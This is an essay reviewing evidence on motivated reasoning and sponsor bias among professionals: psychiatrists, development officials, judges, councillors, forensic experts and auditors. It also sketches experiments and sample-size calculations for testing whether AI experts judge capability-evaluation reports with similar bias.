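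In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic drug, without telling them the experiment's aim. They varied both the funding label and the result, and analysed 393 replies. The funding label made almost no difference to the average credibility score, which was 4.64 with company funding and 4.76 without it, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect.

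The result of the drug trial mattered more. Psychiatrists gave the trial 5.10 when the new drug was no better than an existing one and 4.29 when it was better. They probably did not want the drug to fail. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists distrusted favorable results because they knew successful trials are more likely to be published. AI experts could have equally good reasons to distrust one kind of result. A test for bias should therefore compare people with opposite stakes, since everyone may have reason to doubt the same report.

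The 14 psychiatrists who had recently received money from a drug company rated the trial 1.27 points more credible than the others did. Psychiatrists with research experience rated it 0.6 points less credible. Neither difference shows bias, because doctors who think well of drug trials may be more likely to work with companies, and researchers may be stricter.

### An experiment on AI experts

Suppose experimenters write a short report on an AI model that tried to break into 60 computer systems. Half of the readers learn that it succeeded 39 times (65%), and the rest that it succeeded 9 times (15%). A reader who expected 40% would find both results equally far from that guess. The reports are otherwise identical, and readers rate the quality of the report's methods from 1 to 10.

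The experimenters would have to choose the report's flaws carefully, because many flaws in AI tests undermine only one kind of result. If the testers gave the model just one attempt at each system, a low score is weak evidence that the model is harmless, but a high score is even more convincing. If the model had seen the solutions in its training data, a high score is doubtful instead. A skilled reader would notice either flaw and rightly rate the two versions differently, so if one group of experts happened to prefer the better-supported result, their skill would look like bias. A flaw that weakens both results about equally would be safer, such as having one person score every attempt with nobody checking.

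The experimenters could also tell some readers that the model's developer ran the test and others that an outside institute did. Even unbiased readers should respond to this, since they should trust a developer more when it reports that its own model succeeded at something dangerous than when it reports that the model failed. The useful comparison is again between experts with different stakes who read the same version. For example, staff at two rival developers might each give higher ratings to reports that carried their own company's name. A shared belief that one company tests more carefully could not explain both preferences, though inside knowledge could. To avoid deceiving anyone, the experimenters could use a real report that a developer and an institute wrote together, and name only one of them at first.

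Several weeks earlier, participants would complete a separate survey about their employer, equity, funding and public positions. They would also say what success rate they expected from such a model and which result they or their organisation would prefer. The delay would make the experiment's aim harder to guess. The experimenters would also publish their predictions for each group in advance, to avoid the sign problem.

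The survey would include a test of expertise, with questions such as whether 9 successes out of 60 are clearly different from 14 out of 60. The test would have to be hard enough to separate good readers of evidence from very good ones, which the numeracy test used by Connor and colleagues could not do. Years of experience would be a poor substitute, because senior staff often have more equity and a longer public record to defend.

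The analysis could then use this equation:

rating = a + b × congenial + c × expertise + d × (congenial × expertise)

Here "congenial" is 1 if the reader welcomes the result and 0 if not, and "expertise" is 1 for readers who score in the top half on the test and 0 for the rest. b is the bias among less expert readers, and c is how much more generous or severe experts are than other readers towards uncongenial reports. The most important number is d, the interaction between expertise and congeniality.

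Suppose less expert readers rate congenial reports 6.0 and uncongenial ones 5.4, a gap of 0.6, while experts rate them 5.5 and 4.5, a gap of 1.0. Then d, the difference between the two gaps, is 0.4, which would support the idea that expertise makes the bias worse. If the gap were 0.6 in both groups, d would be zero, as Stagnaro and colleagues found for numeracy. A negative d would mean that expertise reduces the bias.

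A positive d would still not prove that wishes caused it, because experts with different stakes usually have different priors. Comparing experts who gave the same prior in the earlier survey would help. A stronger test would use Little and Nunnari's method, randomly assigning experts to argue for or against the model's release either before or after they read the report.

### The median test with an AI quantity

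Thaler's test, in which participants judge a message saying that the true answer is above or below their median guess, would also work with experts. The experimenters would need numbers that are known but unpublished, so that nobody could look them up. For example, they could ask what percentage of a private set of security tasks a particular model completed.

Suppose a safety researcher has argued publicly that such models are dangerous, and gives a median guess of 40%. She should be no more inclined to believe a message that the answer is higher than a message that it is lower. If she and her colleagues give "higher" messages a 58% chance of being true and "lower" messages 49%, they are putting more trust in messages that support their position. Motivated reasoning should produce the opposite pattern among developers' staff who want the model to look harmless. The experimenters should also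 include questions where a lower number would be the alarming one, in case some people tend to believe "higher" messages regardless of their position.

Experts probably understand medians better than the public does, which would remove one worry about Thaler's original results. But they may also care more about how their answers look, and Thaler's payments would do little to discourage an answer that favors their own side. Under his scoring rule, someone who thought a message was 50% likely to be true would expect 75 points for saying so and 74 for claiming 60%, and the lost point was worth about one cent. Experiments on experts would need larger rewards and anonymous answers.

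The test also covers only part of an expert's work, because it measures trust in a one-line message. The report experiment measures how people judge methods, which give experts more opportunities to find fault.

### How many experts it would take

The results from the Dutch psychiatrists allow a rough calculation. Their credibility scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Suppose AI experts vary as much, and rate congenial reports 0.8 points higher than uncongenial ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that bias at the usual 5% significance level, with each person reading one report, the number of people needed is:

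4 × (2.8 × 1.9 / 0.8)² ≈ 180

Finding out whether expertise changes the bias is much harder. In the example above, the gap was 1.0 for experts and 0.6 for the rest, so the difference to detect is only 0.4. Half the difference needs four times as many people. Comparing two gaps instead of two averages multiplies the number by four again:

16 × (2.8 × 1.9 / 0.4)² ≈ 2,830

About a quarter of the psychiatrists Tijdink and colleagues invited completed the survey. At that rate, the experimenters would have to invite more than 11,000 people.

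The study would need fewer people if each person read several reports, because the experimenters could then compare ratings from the same reader. If everyone reads two congenial and two uncongenial reports, and 40% of the variation in ratings comes from some people being stricter than others, the number of people needed falls to about 425. However, readers who see four similar reports may guess the study's aim.

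The median test needs fewer people still to detect an overall bias. Thaler estimated his 9-point gap with a standard error of 0.6 points, using about 900 people who each judged around nine political messages. If experts' answers varied as much as theirs did, the numbers would be roughly these:

| Experiment | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One report each: overall bias | 0.8 points out of 10 | 180 |
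| One report each: effect of expertise on bias | 0.4 points out of 10 | 2,830 |
| Four reports each: effect of expertise on bias | 0.4 points out of 10 | 425 |
| Nine median questions each: overall bias | 9 percentage points | 30 |
| Nine median questions each: effect of expertise on bias | 4.5 percentage points | 500 |

The figures for the median test are probably optimistic, because party supporters have a preferred answer on many subjects, while an AI expert may have a clear stake in only two or three. If each expert answered three questions, the figures would roughly triple.

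There are enough AI researchers for a large experiment. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 8,387 reviewers for ICML, another large machine learning conference, said they would accept either of two policies on using AI to write reviews. The organisers randomly assigned 1,920 of them to one policy or the other. But most such reviewers do not assess dangerous capabilities for a living, and many may have no strong stake in the answer.

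The specialists who do this work are a much smaller group. If 100 of them took part and read one report each, the experiment would probably detect an effect of expertise only if the bias of more and less expert readers differed by at least 2.1 points. That difference is more than twice the bias assumed in the calculation, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter.

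## Civil servants, judges and politicians reading evidence in their own field

No one has yet run such an experiment on AI specialists, so the nearest evidence comes from other professions. Researchers have given development officials, judges and local politicians contentious material like that they might see at work. Only the judges, and lawyers tested alongside them, seemed to keep their own views out of their answers.

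### Development officials and the minimum wage

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. Both employers required their staff to be impartial.

The researchers assigned a fifth of the staff the skin cream table from the original numeracy experiment. The rest saw the same four numbers in a story about a country that had let local authorities set their own minimum wage. Their table showed the number of places where the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen, with and without a minimum wage increase. As before, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants.

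On the skin cream table, 65% of staff answered correctly, far more than in the original American sample. On the minimum wage table, 45% did, which is worse than guessing.

Banuri and colleagues treat this drop in accuracy as a sign of bias, but it is weak evidence of bias because the two stories differ in more than ideology. The skin cream text explains that rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, so a test needs a comparison group, and that the two groups were not the same size. People who take the usual shortcuts overlook these points, and the minimum wage text mentions neither. The skin cream study was also an experiment, while the minimum wage study only observed what happened in different places. An economist might have distrusted the minimum wage study for that reason and answered from general knowledge. Accuracy could therefore have fallen even among people who didn't care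 what the answer was.

A second result avoids this problem because it compares people who read the same story. Staff rated their views on a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as an incentive). When the table showed that raising the minimum wage reduced the incomes of the poor, staff at the egalitarian end were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those in the middle. When it showed the opposite, staff at the other end were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly than those in the middle. Views about equality made no detectable difference on the skin cream tables, so neither group was simply better at arithmetic.

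Accuracy differed between the two ends of the scale by about 13 points on one table and 14 on the other. These figures are a statistical model's estimates for people with extreme views. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale, at 4.2 in DfID and 4.9 in the World Bank, so a typical official was probably less biased.

Expectations rather than wishes could have caused the bias, as in the experiments on attitudes to AI. Banuri and colleagues call the result confirmation bias. They asked about ideology but not about what staff expected the study to find.

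Staff whose highest degree was in economics were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, whichever story they read. But their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's when the subject changed from skin cream to minimum wages, and the same was true of staff who worked on poverty. Stagnaro and colleagues found a similar pattern for numeracy. The test on economists measured only the drop between the two stories, so it does not show whether their politics affected their answers less than other people's did.

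Banuri and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, who used economists' earlier papers to estimate their political leanings. Those leanings predicted the size of the effects the economists reported in later work, on questions such as how strongly people respond to taxes. The economists may have reached both their politics and their results honestly, from the same view of how markets work, but their training had not made them agree.

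### Talking it over

Banuri and colleagues then tested discussion as a possible remedy at a retreat for DfID economists. In the morning, 81 economists each read one version of the minimum wage table and answered alone. In the afternoon, the researchers randomly paired people who had seen the same version, and each pair discussed it before answering again. Three people had left early, so there were 39 pairs. Accuracy rose by 12%.

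Discussion may not have caused the improvement, because everyone had already tried the problem once and no comparison group answered twice without talking. The result also covers only accuracy, so the pairs could have been right more often while still favouring answers that suited their politics.

If half the economists were right when they worked alone, 75% of random pairs would contain at least one who was right. Accuracy would then have risen from 50% to 75% if that person always convinced their partner. The actual rise was smaller, which suggests that some people who had the right answer failed to convince their partner, though 39 pairs are too few to be sure.

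The same economists also chose between a safe and a risky treatment for an invented disease. Those told how many people would die were 17% more likely to choose the risky treatment than those told how many would be saved. Discussion did not reduce this difference. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps with problems where one person can demonstrate the answer to another. The table is such a problem, but the choice of treatment depends on how much risk a person is willing to take.

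### Judges and ambiguous laws

*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence that a profession can protect judgement. The researchers asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on two invented cases. Each case depended on the meaning of an ambiguous law, and the researchers varied a detail irrelevant to that meaning.

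In the first case, the law prohibited leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife reserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the United States illegally. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers building a fence to keep them out.

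In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, warning it that a job applicant was on the opposite side of the abortion debate. He claimed not to know that the leak was illegal. The centre gave out information about abortion services in one version of the case and counselled women on alternatives to abortion in the other.

Participants also answered four questions about their values, such as whether wealth should be more equal and whether government should stop telling people how to live. These values had a large effect on how members of the public ruled. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the fence builders. Among those with the opposite values, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders.

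Across both cases, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find that someone had broken the law when that verdict suited their values. The estimate was 12 points for law students, 2 for lawyers and −5 for judges, meaning that judges leaned very slightly the other way. The judges' estimate had a margin of error of 12 points, so their true bias could have been anywhere from −17 to 7. They were clearly less biased than the public, but the study can't rule out a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculate that their results were 20 times more probable if judges had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times more probable than if they had a bias of 5 points.

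The margins of error for lawyers and students were 14 points. Lawyers could therefore have had a bias of up to 16 points, and students could have had anything from no bias to as much as the public showed. This makes it hard to say how much of the protection against bias comes from law school and how much from later practice.

Judges and lawyers also found the cases easier than the public did. In the police case, more than 80% of lawyers found that the officer had broken the law, whichever centre he had helped and whatever their own values. Such strong agreement leaves little variation for their values to explain. The experiment suggests that training can settle questions that look open to outsiders, but it is weaker evidence about cases that divide judges. Participants knew the researchers were studying legal reasoning, so the judges may have taken particular care to look impartial.

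Judges' politics may still affect some of their rulings. In an earlier study that Kahan and colleagues review, Redding and Reppucci asked judges and law students about the death penalty. The students' rulings on whether to admit evidence about deterrence followed their politics, but the judges' did not. Both groups' rulings on whether the death penalty was constitutional followed their politics. Kahan and colleagues do not count this as bias, because the constitutional question itself calls for a moral judgement.

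Kahan and colleagues concluded that judges were no better protected from motivated reasoning than anyone else on questions outside the law. Judges with different values disagreed about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, much as the public did. But this part of the study only surveyed participants' opinions, without giving them evidence to judge or varying what they saw, so different prior beliefs could explain the disagreement. The claim that experts are protected only within their own field therefore has weaker support than the finding about legal cases.

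### Danish councillors who had to justify their answers

Danish local councillors regularly decide whether to pay private companies to run public services, which the country's parties have argued about for decades. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2020) tested 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Participants first said whether they preferred public or private provision. They then saw how many users were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two elderly care providers, and said which performed better. One provider had satisfied 83.0% of its users and the other 74.7%.

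Some participants saw the providers labelled "A" and "B", and their attitudes had no clear effect on their answers. Others learned that one provider was municipal and the other private. Some of this second group also learned in advance that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. The estimated share of correct answers among people at the two ends of the attitude scale was as follows:

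| Group | Result least welcome | Result most welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors who had to justify their answer | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public who had to justify their answer | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Councillors and members of the public were both clearly biased when they didn't have to justify their answers, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. The Tetlock experiments that Kunda reviewed suggest that having to justify an answer should reduce bias if people know about the requirement before they see the evidence. In this study, the requirement made councillors more biased. It may have made the public less biased, but that result was uncertain and disappeared when Christensen and Moynihan included people who had failed an attention check.

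Carelessness probably doesn't explain this. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors compared two schools by opening boxes of information on a screen. Those who had to justify their choice looked at the information for 29.3 seconds, and the others for 24.3 seconds. If the same happened with elderly care, the councillors may have used the extra time to build a case for what they already believed.

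Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to do this because voters punish them for changing their minds. In line with this idea, justification increased the bias among councillors who had served at least five years but had no detectable effect on those elected the year before. But both estimates were so imprecise that the difference could easily have been due to chance. Among the public, justification helped those most interested in politics the most, which counts against another possible explanation, that people who become politicians already have strong political interests.

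The experienced councillors also changed their arguments to suit the result. They tended to cite the figures when these supported their view, and more often wrote about matters such as fairness or staff training when the figures did not. Some of their wrong answers may therefore not have been misreadings. The question was which provider performed best, and a councillor could see that one had more satisfied users but still think the other better. The councillors were biased in that they raised these other matters mainly when the figures were unwelcome.

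In a 2018 study of schools, Christensen and colleagues found that left-leaning politicians usually considered pupils' well-being more important than academic results, but reversed this ranking when they learned that public schools had better academic results than private ones. An AI expert could similarly call a test unrealistic only after seeing the score.

More evidence may not reduce motivated reasoning. Christensen and Moynihan report that when Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave Danish politicians more policy information, the politicians' motivated reasoning increased, and that members of the public did not react this way.

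The wording of the task may have contributed to the councillors' response. They were asked what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, which invites people to argue a case. Little and Nunnari likewise found more bias among people who knew from the start which side they would have to argue. Asking the councillors to explain how they had compared the two providers might have had a different effect.

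### Shared standards and feedback

Perhaps a profession protects judgement only when its members share standards for a good answer and regularly find out when they are wrong. Kahan and colleagues emphasise the standards, arguing that lawyers learn through training and practice to notice the legally relevant features of a case and ignore the rest. The role of feedback is more speculative because none of these experiments measured it.

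The death penalty study supports the idea that shared standards matter. Judges' politics affected their rulings when the law left room for moral judgement, but not when they applied rules of evidence. Higher courts can review both kinds of ruling, so feedback alone does not explain the difference.

The development officials' results are harder to explain. Economists learn an agreed way to read a table of four numbers, yet their accuracy fell as much as other people's when the subject changed. A standard may help only if people apply it out of habit. Officials probably spend little time working out percentages from raw counts, and if they misread a table in a report, they may never find out.

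Councillors receive plenty of feedback, but it comes from voters and party colleagues, who may reward consistency more than accuracy, so it could strengthen a bias. Lawyers are paid to argue for one side, yet they showed no clear bias in the legal cases. However, nobody had hired them for those cases, and experts hired by one side may behave differently.

Even scientists who know a field's methods well may judge a study's methods by its result. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan (2016) describes an experiment by Koehler (1993) on scientists who had spent years defending or debunking claims of psychic powers. They reviewed an invented study that either supported or contradicted such claims, and rated its methods more highly when the result fitted their position. Prior beliefs could explain this, but Kahan suggests that professional judgement may not protect scientists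 from motivated reasoning when their standing depends on a particular claim. He also warns that experts may agree on a view because their field treats it as a sign of basic competence, whether or not it is true.

Shared standards explain the results fairly well, but the feedback explanation is mostly guesswork. The studies also differed in country, task and type of participant. A better test would give the same judges both a legal case and a table about gun control, to see whether they were biased only when reading the table.

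### Which AI judgements are similar?

If the explanation is right, AI experts should be least prone to motivated reasoning on narrow questions that they can check quickly. Examples are whether a program written by a model works, whether a model gained access to the computer it was attacking, and whether the official answer to a test question is wrong. Two experts with opposite views on AI risk can examine the same record, and one can show the other any mistake. Discussion is likely to help here, as it may have helped the DfID economists.

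It is harder to judge whether a test has revealed everything a model can do. Testers may agree that the model needs suitable tools and several attempts but disagree about how many attempts are enough. If another team later gets the same model to complete a task it had failed, the first test clearly underestimated the model. But a tester who exaggerates what a model could do outside the laboratory may never be corrected so clearly.

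Experts have much less to guide them when they estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or decide what a laboratory demonstration implies about future systems. They have no agreed method for these questions and may wait decades for an answer. Like the scientists in Koehler's experiment, some have also built their reputations on a particular view. Legal training did little to stop judges from disagreeing about climate change, and technical knowledge may do little more to protect these experts from motivated reasoning.

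Asking such experts to defend their estimates against an opponent could make them more biased, as it did with the councillors. It might be better to ask them, before a test, which results would change their minds and by how much. They would then find it harder to change their standards after seeing the results.

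## Experts paid by one side

Unlike the judges and lawyers who kept their politics out of the invented cases, many experts have a client to please. Psychologists testify for the prosecution or the defence, companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and drug makers fund trials of their own drugs. AI developers likewise pay many of the people who test their models. The strongest evidence that a client can shift an expert's judgement comes from the courts, because one group of researchers randomly assigned each expert to a side.

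### The same files for both sides

Some American states can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence ends if experts consider him dangerous enough, and either side in such a case may hire an expert to score his risk. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' risk but deceived them about which side had hired them.

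The experts first received free training on two common scoring instruments. Three weeks later they returned for what they believed was a real consultation, at $100 a file. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how a lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence, and he argued for whichever side he had named. He also hinted at more paid work. Everyone then scored the same offenders from the same files. Only four people guessed that it was an experiment.

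The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires a lot of judgement. Assessors rate traits such as glibness and superficial charm to reach a total score between 0 and 40. The Static-99R mostly records facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher than the defence's experts did. In research settings, two assessors' scores for the same person are within two points of each other 92% of the time. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary within a group). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

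The gap on the Static-99R was smaller. It was statistically significant for only one of four offenders, according to RSOL Wisconsin's blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). Clients therefore seem to have less influence over scores on scales that mostly record facts, though other differences between the two instruments could also matter.

Even a factual score such as an offender's Static-99R has to be interpreted, and the group of past offenders an evaluator compares him with affects how dangerous he looks. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, who tended to choose the comparison groups and time spans that suited the side they usually worked for.

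Pacific Standard also reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. One of the researchers said that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the client. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average gap of three points and a rate of 29% imply that the experts varied a good deal regardless of who hired them, and that about 13% of pairs would have been that far apart, in that direction, even if the client had made no difference. On this rough calculation, the client about doubled the number of large disagreements.

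Neither experience, specialty nor attitudes towards sex offenders predicted the differences in scores. But UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* notes that not every expert showed bias, so the average gap may reflect large shifts in some experts and none in others.

### Why chance had to choose the side

Records of real trials cannot show whether working for one side changes an expert's judgement, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out. Suppose five psychologists habitually give offenders of a certain kind a score of 25, and five others give them 19. If the prosecution hires the severe ones and the defence hires the lenient ones, the two sides will be six points apart although nobody has changed their mind. If the psychologists are assigned at random, each side will on average get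 the same mix, so a consistent gap must come from something that happened after the assignment. Comparisons of AI researchers by employer cannot rule out selection in this way, because nobody assigns researchers to companies at random.

Experts also select their own clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The 18 people who rejected only the prosecution had an average support for the death penalty of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for anyone. An expert in a real trial may therefore lean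 towards one side before being hired and drift further afterwards.

Random assignment shows that something about working for a side shifted the scores, but not which part of the experience was responsible. Both sides offered the same fee, so its size cannot explain the gap. The lawyer's arguments, a sense of belonging to a team and the hope of future work were all present at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also had no neutral client, so the prosecution's experts may have scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

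### Mixed results in later experiments

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes a German experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students judged an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, which served as a neutral client.

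Participants working for the victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and those working for the defence rated it at about 20. The differences between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Which side participants worked for had a clearer effect on what they considered important. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's chosen evidence from −1, if it all favoured the defence, to +1, if it all favoured the victim's side. The defence's experts scored 0.19 lower on average than those working for the victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just significant.

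The study had been planned for 206 participants, more than half of those recruited were still students, and all of them knew they were in a study. It could easily have missed a moderate effect. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments on credibility judgements that used the same letters from the prosecution and the defence. Sauerland and colleagues produced a bias with these letters, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not. An imaginary client may influence people too weakly for the effect to appear reliably.

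Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy from intelligence work. Half the participants listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and were told to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. This had no detectable effect on their ratings or the evidence they emphasised. The table may fail because people still decide what to put in it.

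### Do experts believe their own figures?

An expert who shades a score to please a client might know what the honest score would be. The researchers who ran the court experiment later asked its participants about bias towards the hiring side, according to their project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. All agreed that it was a problem in their field, but most saw themselves as relatively free of it. Public employees thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. These answers are consistent with an unconscious bias, but people may also be reluctant to admit a deliberate one.

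In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the question more directly with 139 professional auditors from one of America's largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five difficult accounting problems. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake.

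Auditors working for the company approved 29% of its accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also favoured it slightly in their own valuations, but Moore and colleagues did not count that difference as significant. They give a p-value of 0.081, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.046, so one of the two must be wrong. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which may have made the auditors wary. Years of experience made no difference.

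Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate public statements from private beliefs. They put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with the buyer of a company, its seller and an agent for each side. The agents first gave public advice on the price. They then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an estimate by eight professors of accounting and finance. The bonus gave agents who had knowingly exaggerated in public a reason to correct the figure in private.

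Moore and colleagues found that agents for the buyers and sellers of a company knew they were somewhat biased but greatly underestimated by how much. Professors had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of $7.8 million. When asked how far their role had shifted their estimates, sellers' agents said $0.89 million and buyers' agents said $0.13 million, which together account for about $1 million of the gap.

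Agents paid according to their client's success did not give detectably more biased private valuations than agents paid a flat fee. In a third experiment with flat fees, the gap was $5.2 million, and getting to know the client had no clear effect on it. Agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' estimate, 57% took it, but only 25% of valuations were that close.

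These results make deliberate exaggeration unlikely to explain most of the private gap, although a $3 bonus is a weak incentive to be careful. The agents had also seen their client's own valuation, which could have pulled their estimates towards it, but the effect of the role remained after Moore and colleagues controlled for this. As in Little and Nunnari's experiment, people who took a side before weighing the evidence found it hard to put it aside later. The auditors in the first experiment gave no private valuations, so it is unknown whether professional auditors would do better in private.

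### How a sponsor gets a good result

Medical research offers far more data on sponsorship, though without random assignment. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, whose latest version dates from 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In this table, a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in sponsored studies:

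| Outcome | Ratio | 95% range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful. Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

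Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, and no worse on the other standard checks. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias these checks cannot detect. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), they list ways this bias could arise, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and the wording of conclusions.

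A company can make its drug look better than it is without anyone misreading data. It could compare a new painkiller with too low a dose of an older one. The new drug would relieve more pain, and an honest statistician would say so. A company could also measure ten outcomes and emphasise the best one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each outcome, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Or the company could run four trials and publish only the two with the best results. Doctors could interpret those two correctly and still overestimate the drug. Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes between company-funded trials and others, but the standard check may miss unpublished trials.

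Part of the gap could arise without bias if companies mainly sponsor trials of products that already look promising, since more of those trials should succeed. That would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, because a better product should improve both. The mismatch is therefore stronger evidence of bias than the gap, although it comes from only six papers.

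A personal stake in a result may affect experts' findings much as a sponsor's stake does. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) covers three instruments for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, including the original Static-99. The correlation between scores and later offending was 0.37 in studies by the instruments' authors and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The authors may have wanted their instruments to succeed, or they may have known better how to use them. Similarly, AI researchers who test their own safety methods may want them to succeed and may also know best how to use them.

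### Does disclosure help?

Journals and professional bodies often ask experts to declare their interests so that readers can allow for them, but readers also need to know how much to allow. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial is favourable for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable result is then 4 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so it should raise a reader's confidence that the drug works from 50% to 80%. Suppose sponsorship raises the rates of favourable results to 88% and 40%, which would make them 1.28 times as common overall, close to Cochrane's figure. A favourable sponsored result is only 2.2 times as likely if the drug works, so it should raise confidence from 50% to 69%. An unfavourable sponsored trial should count slightly more heavily against the drug than an unfavourable independent one.

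Doctors do not seem to agree on how much to discount company-funded research. Company funding lowered trust among the American doctors studied by Kesselheim and colleagues, but hardly affected the Dutch psychiatrists studied by Tijdink and colleagues. The Americans distrusted even rigorous trials if a company had funded them. This was not necessarily a mistake, because Cochrane found the industry effect even though industry-funded studies passed the usual checks about as often as other studies did.

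Disclosing a conflict of interest can also affect the expert. In *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, experienced professional valuers gave estimates that favoured their current client more after disclosing a conflict that was in line with the client's interests. When they had an incentive to act against the client, they moved their valuations in the client's favour, apparently to show loyalty. Disclosure may still be worthwhile, because without it readers cannot discount a conflicted expert's claims at all, but it is a poor substitute for independence. Self-control looks no more promising. In surveys described in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators named willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, while seeing more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

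### Industry money in AI research

Industry ties are common in AI research, and authors do not always declare them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. It takes no position on whether these conflicts do harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations. The five included a vice president at Meta and several company founders whom regulation might affect. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that the five would have argued differently without those jobs.

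Other studies look at what industry-funded researchers work on and whom they cite. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded AI papers receive more citations and increasingly cite each other. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the papers in top journals have industry ties, most of them undisclosed, and that researchers with such ties choose different topics. Companies may have little need to influence findings if they can steer which topics researchers study.

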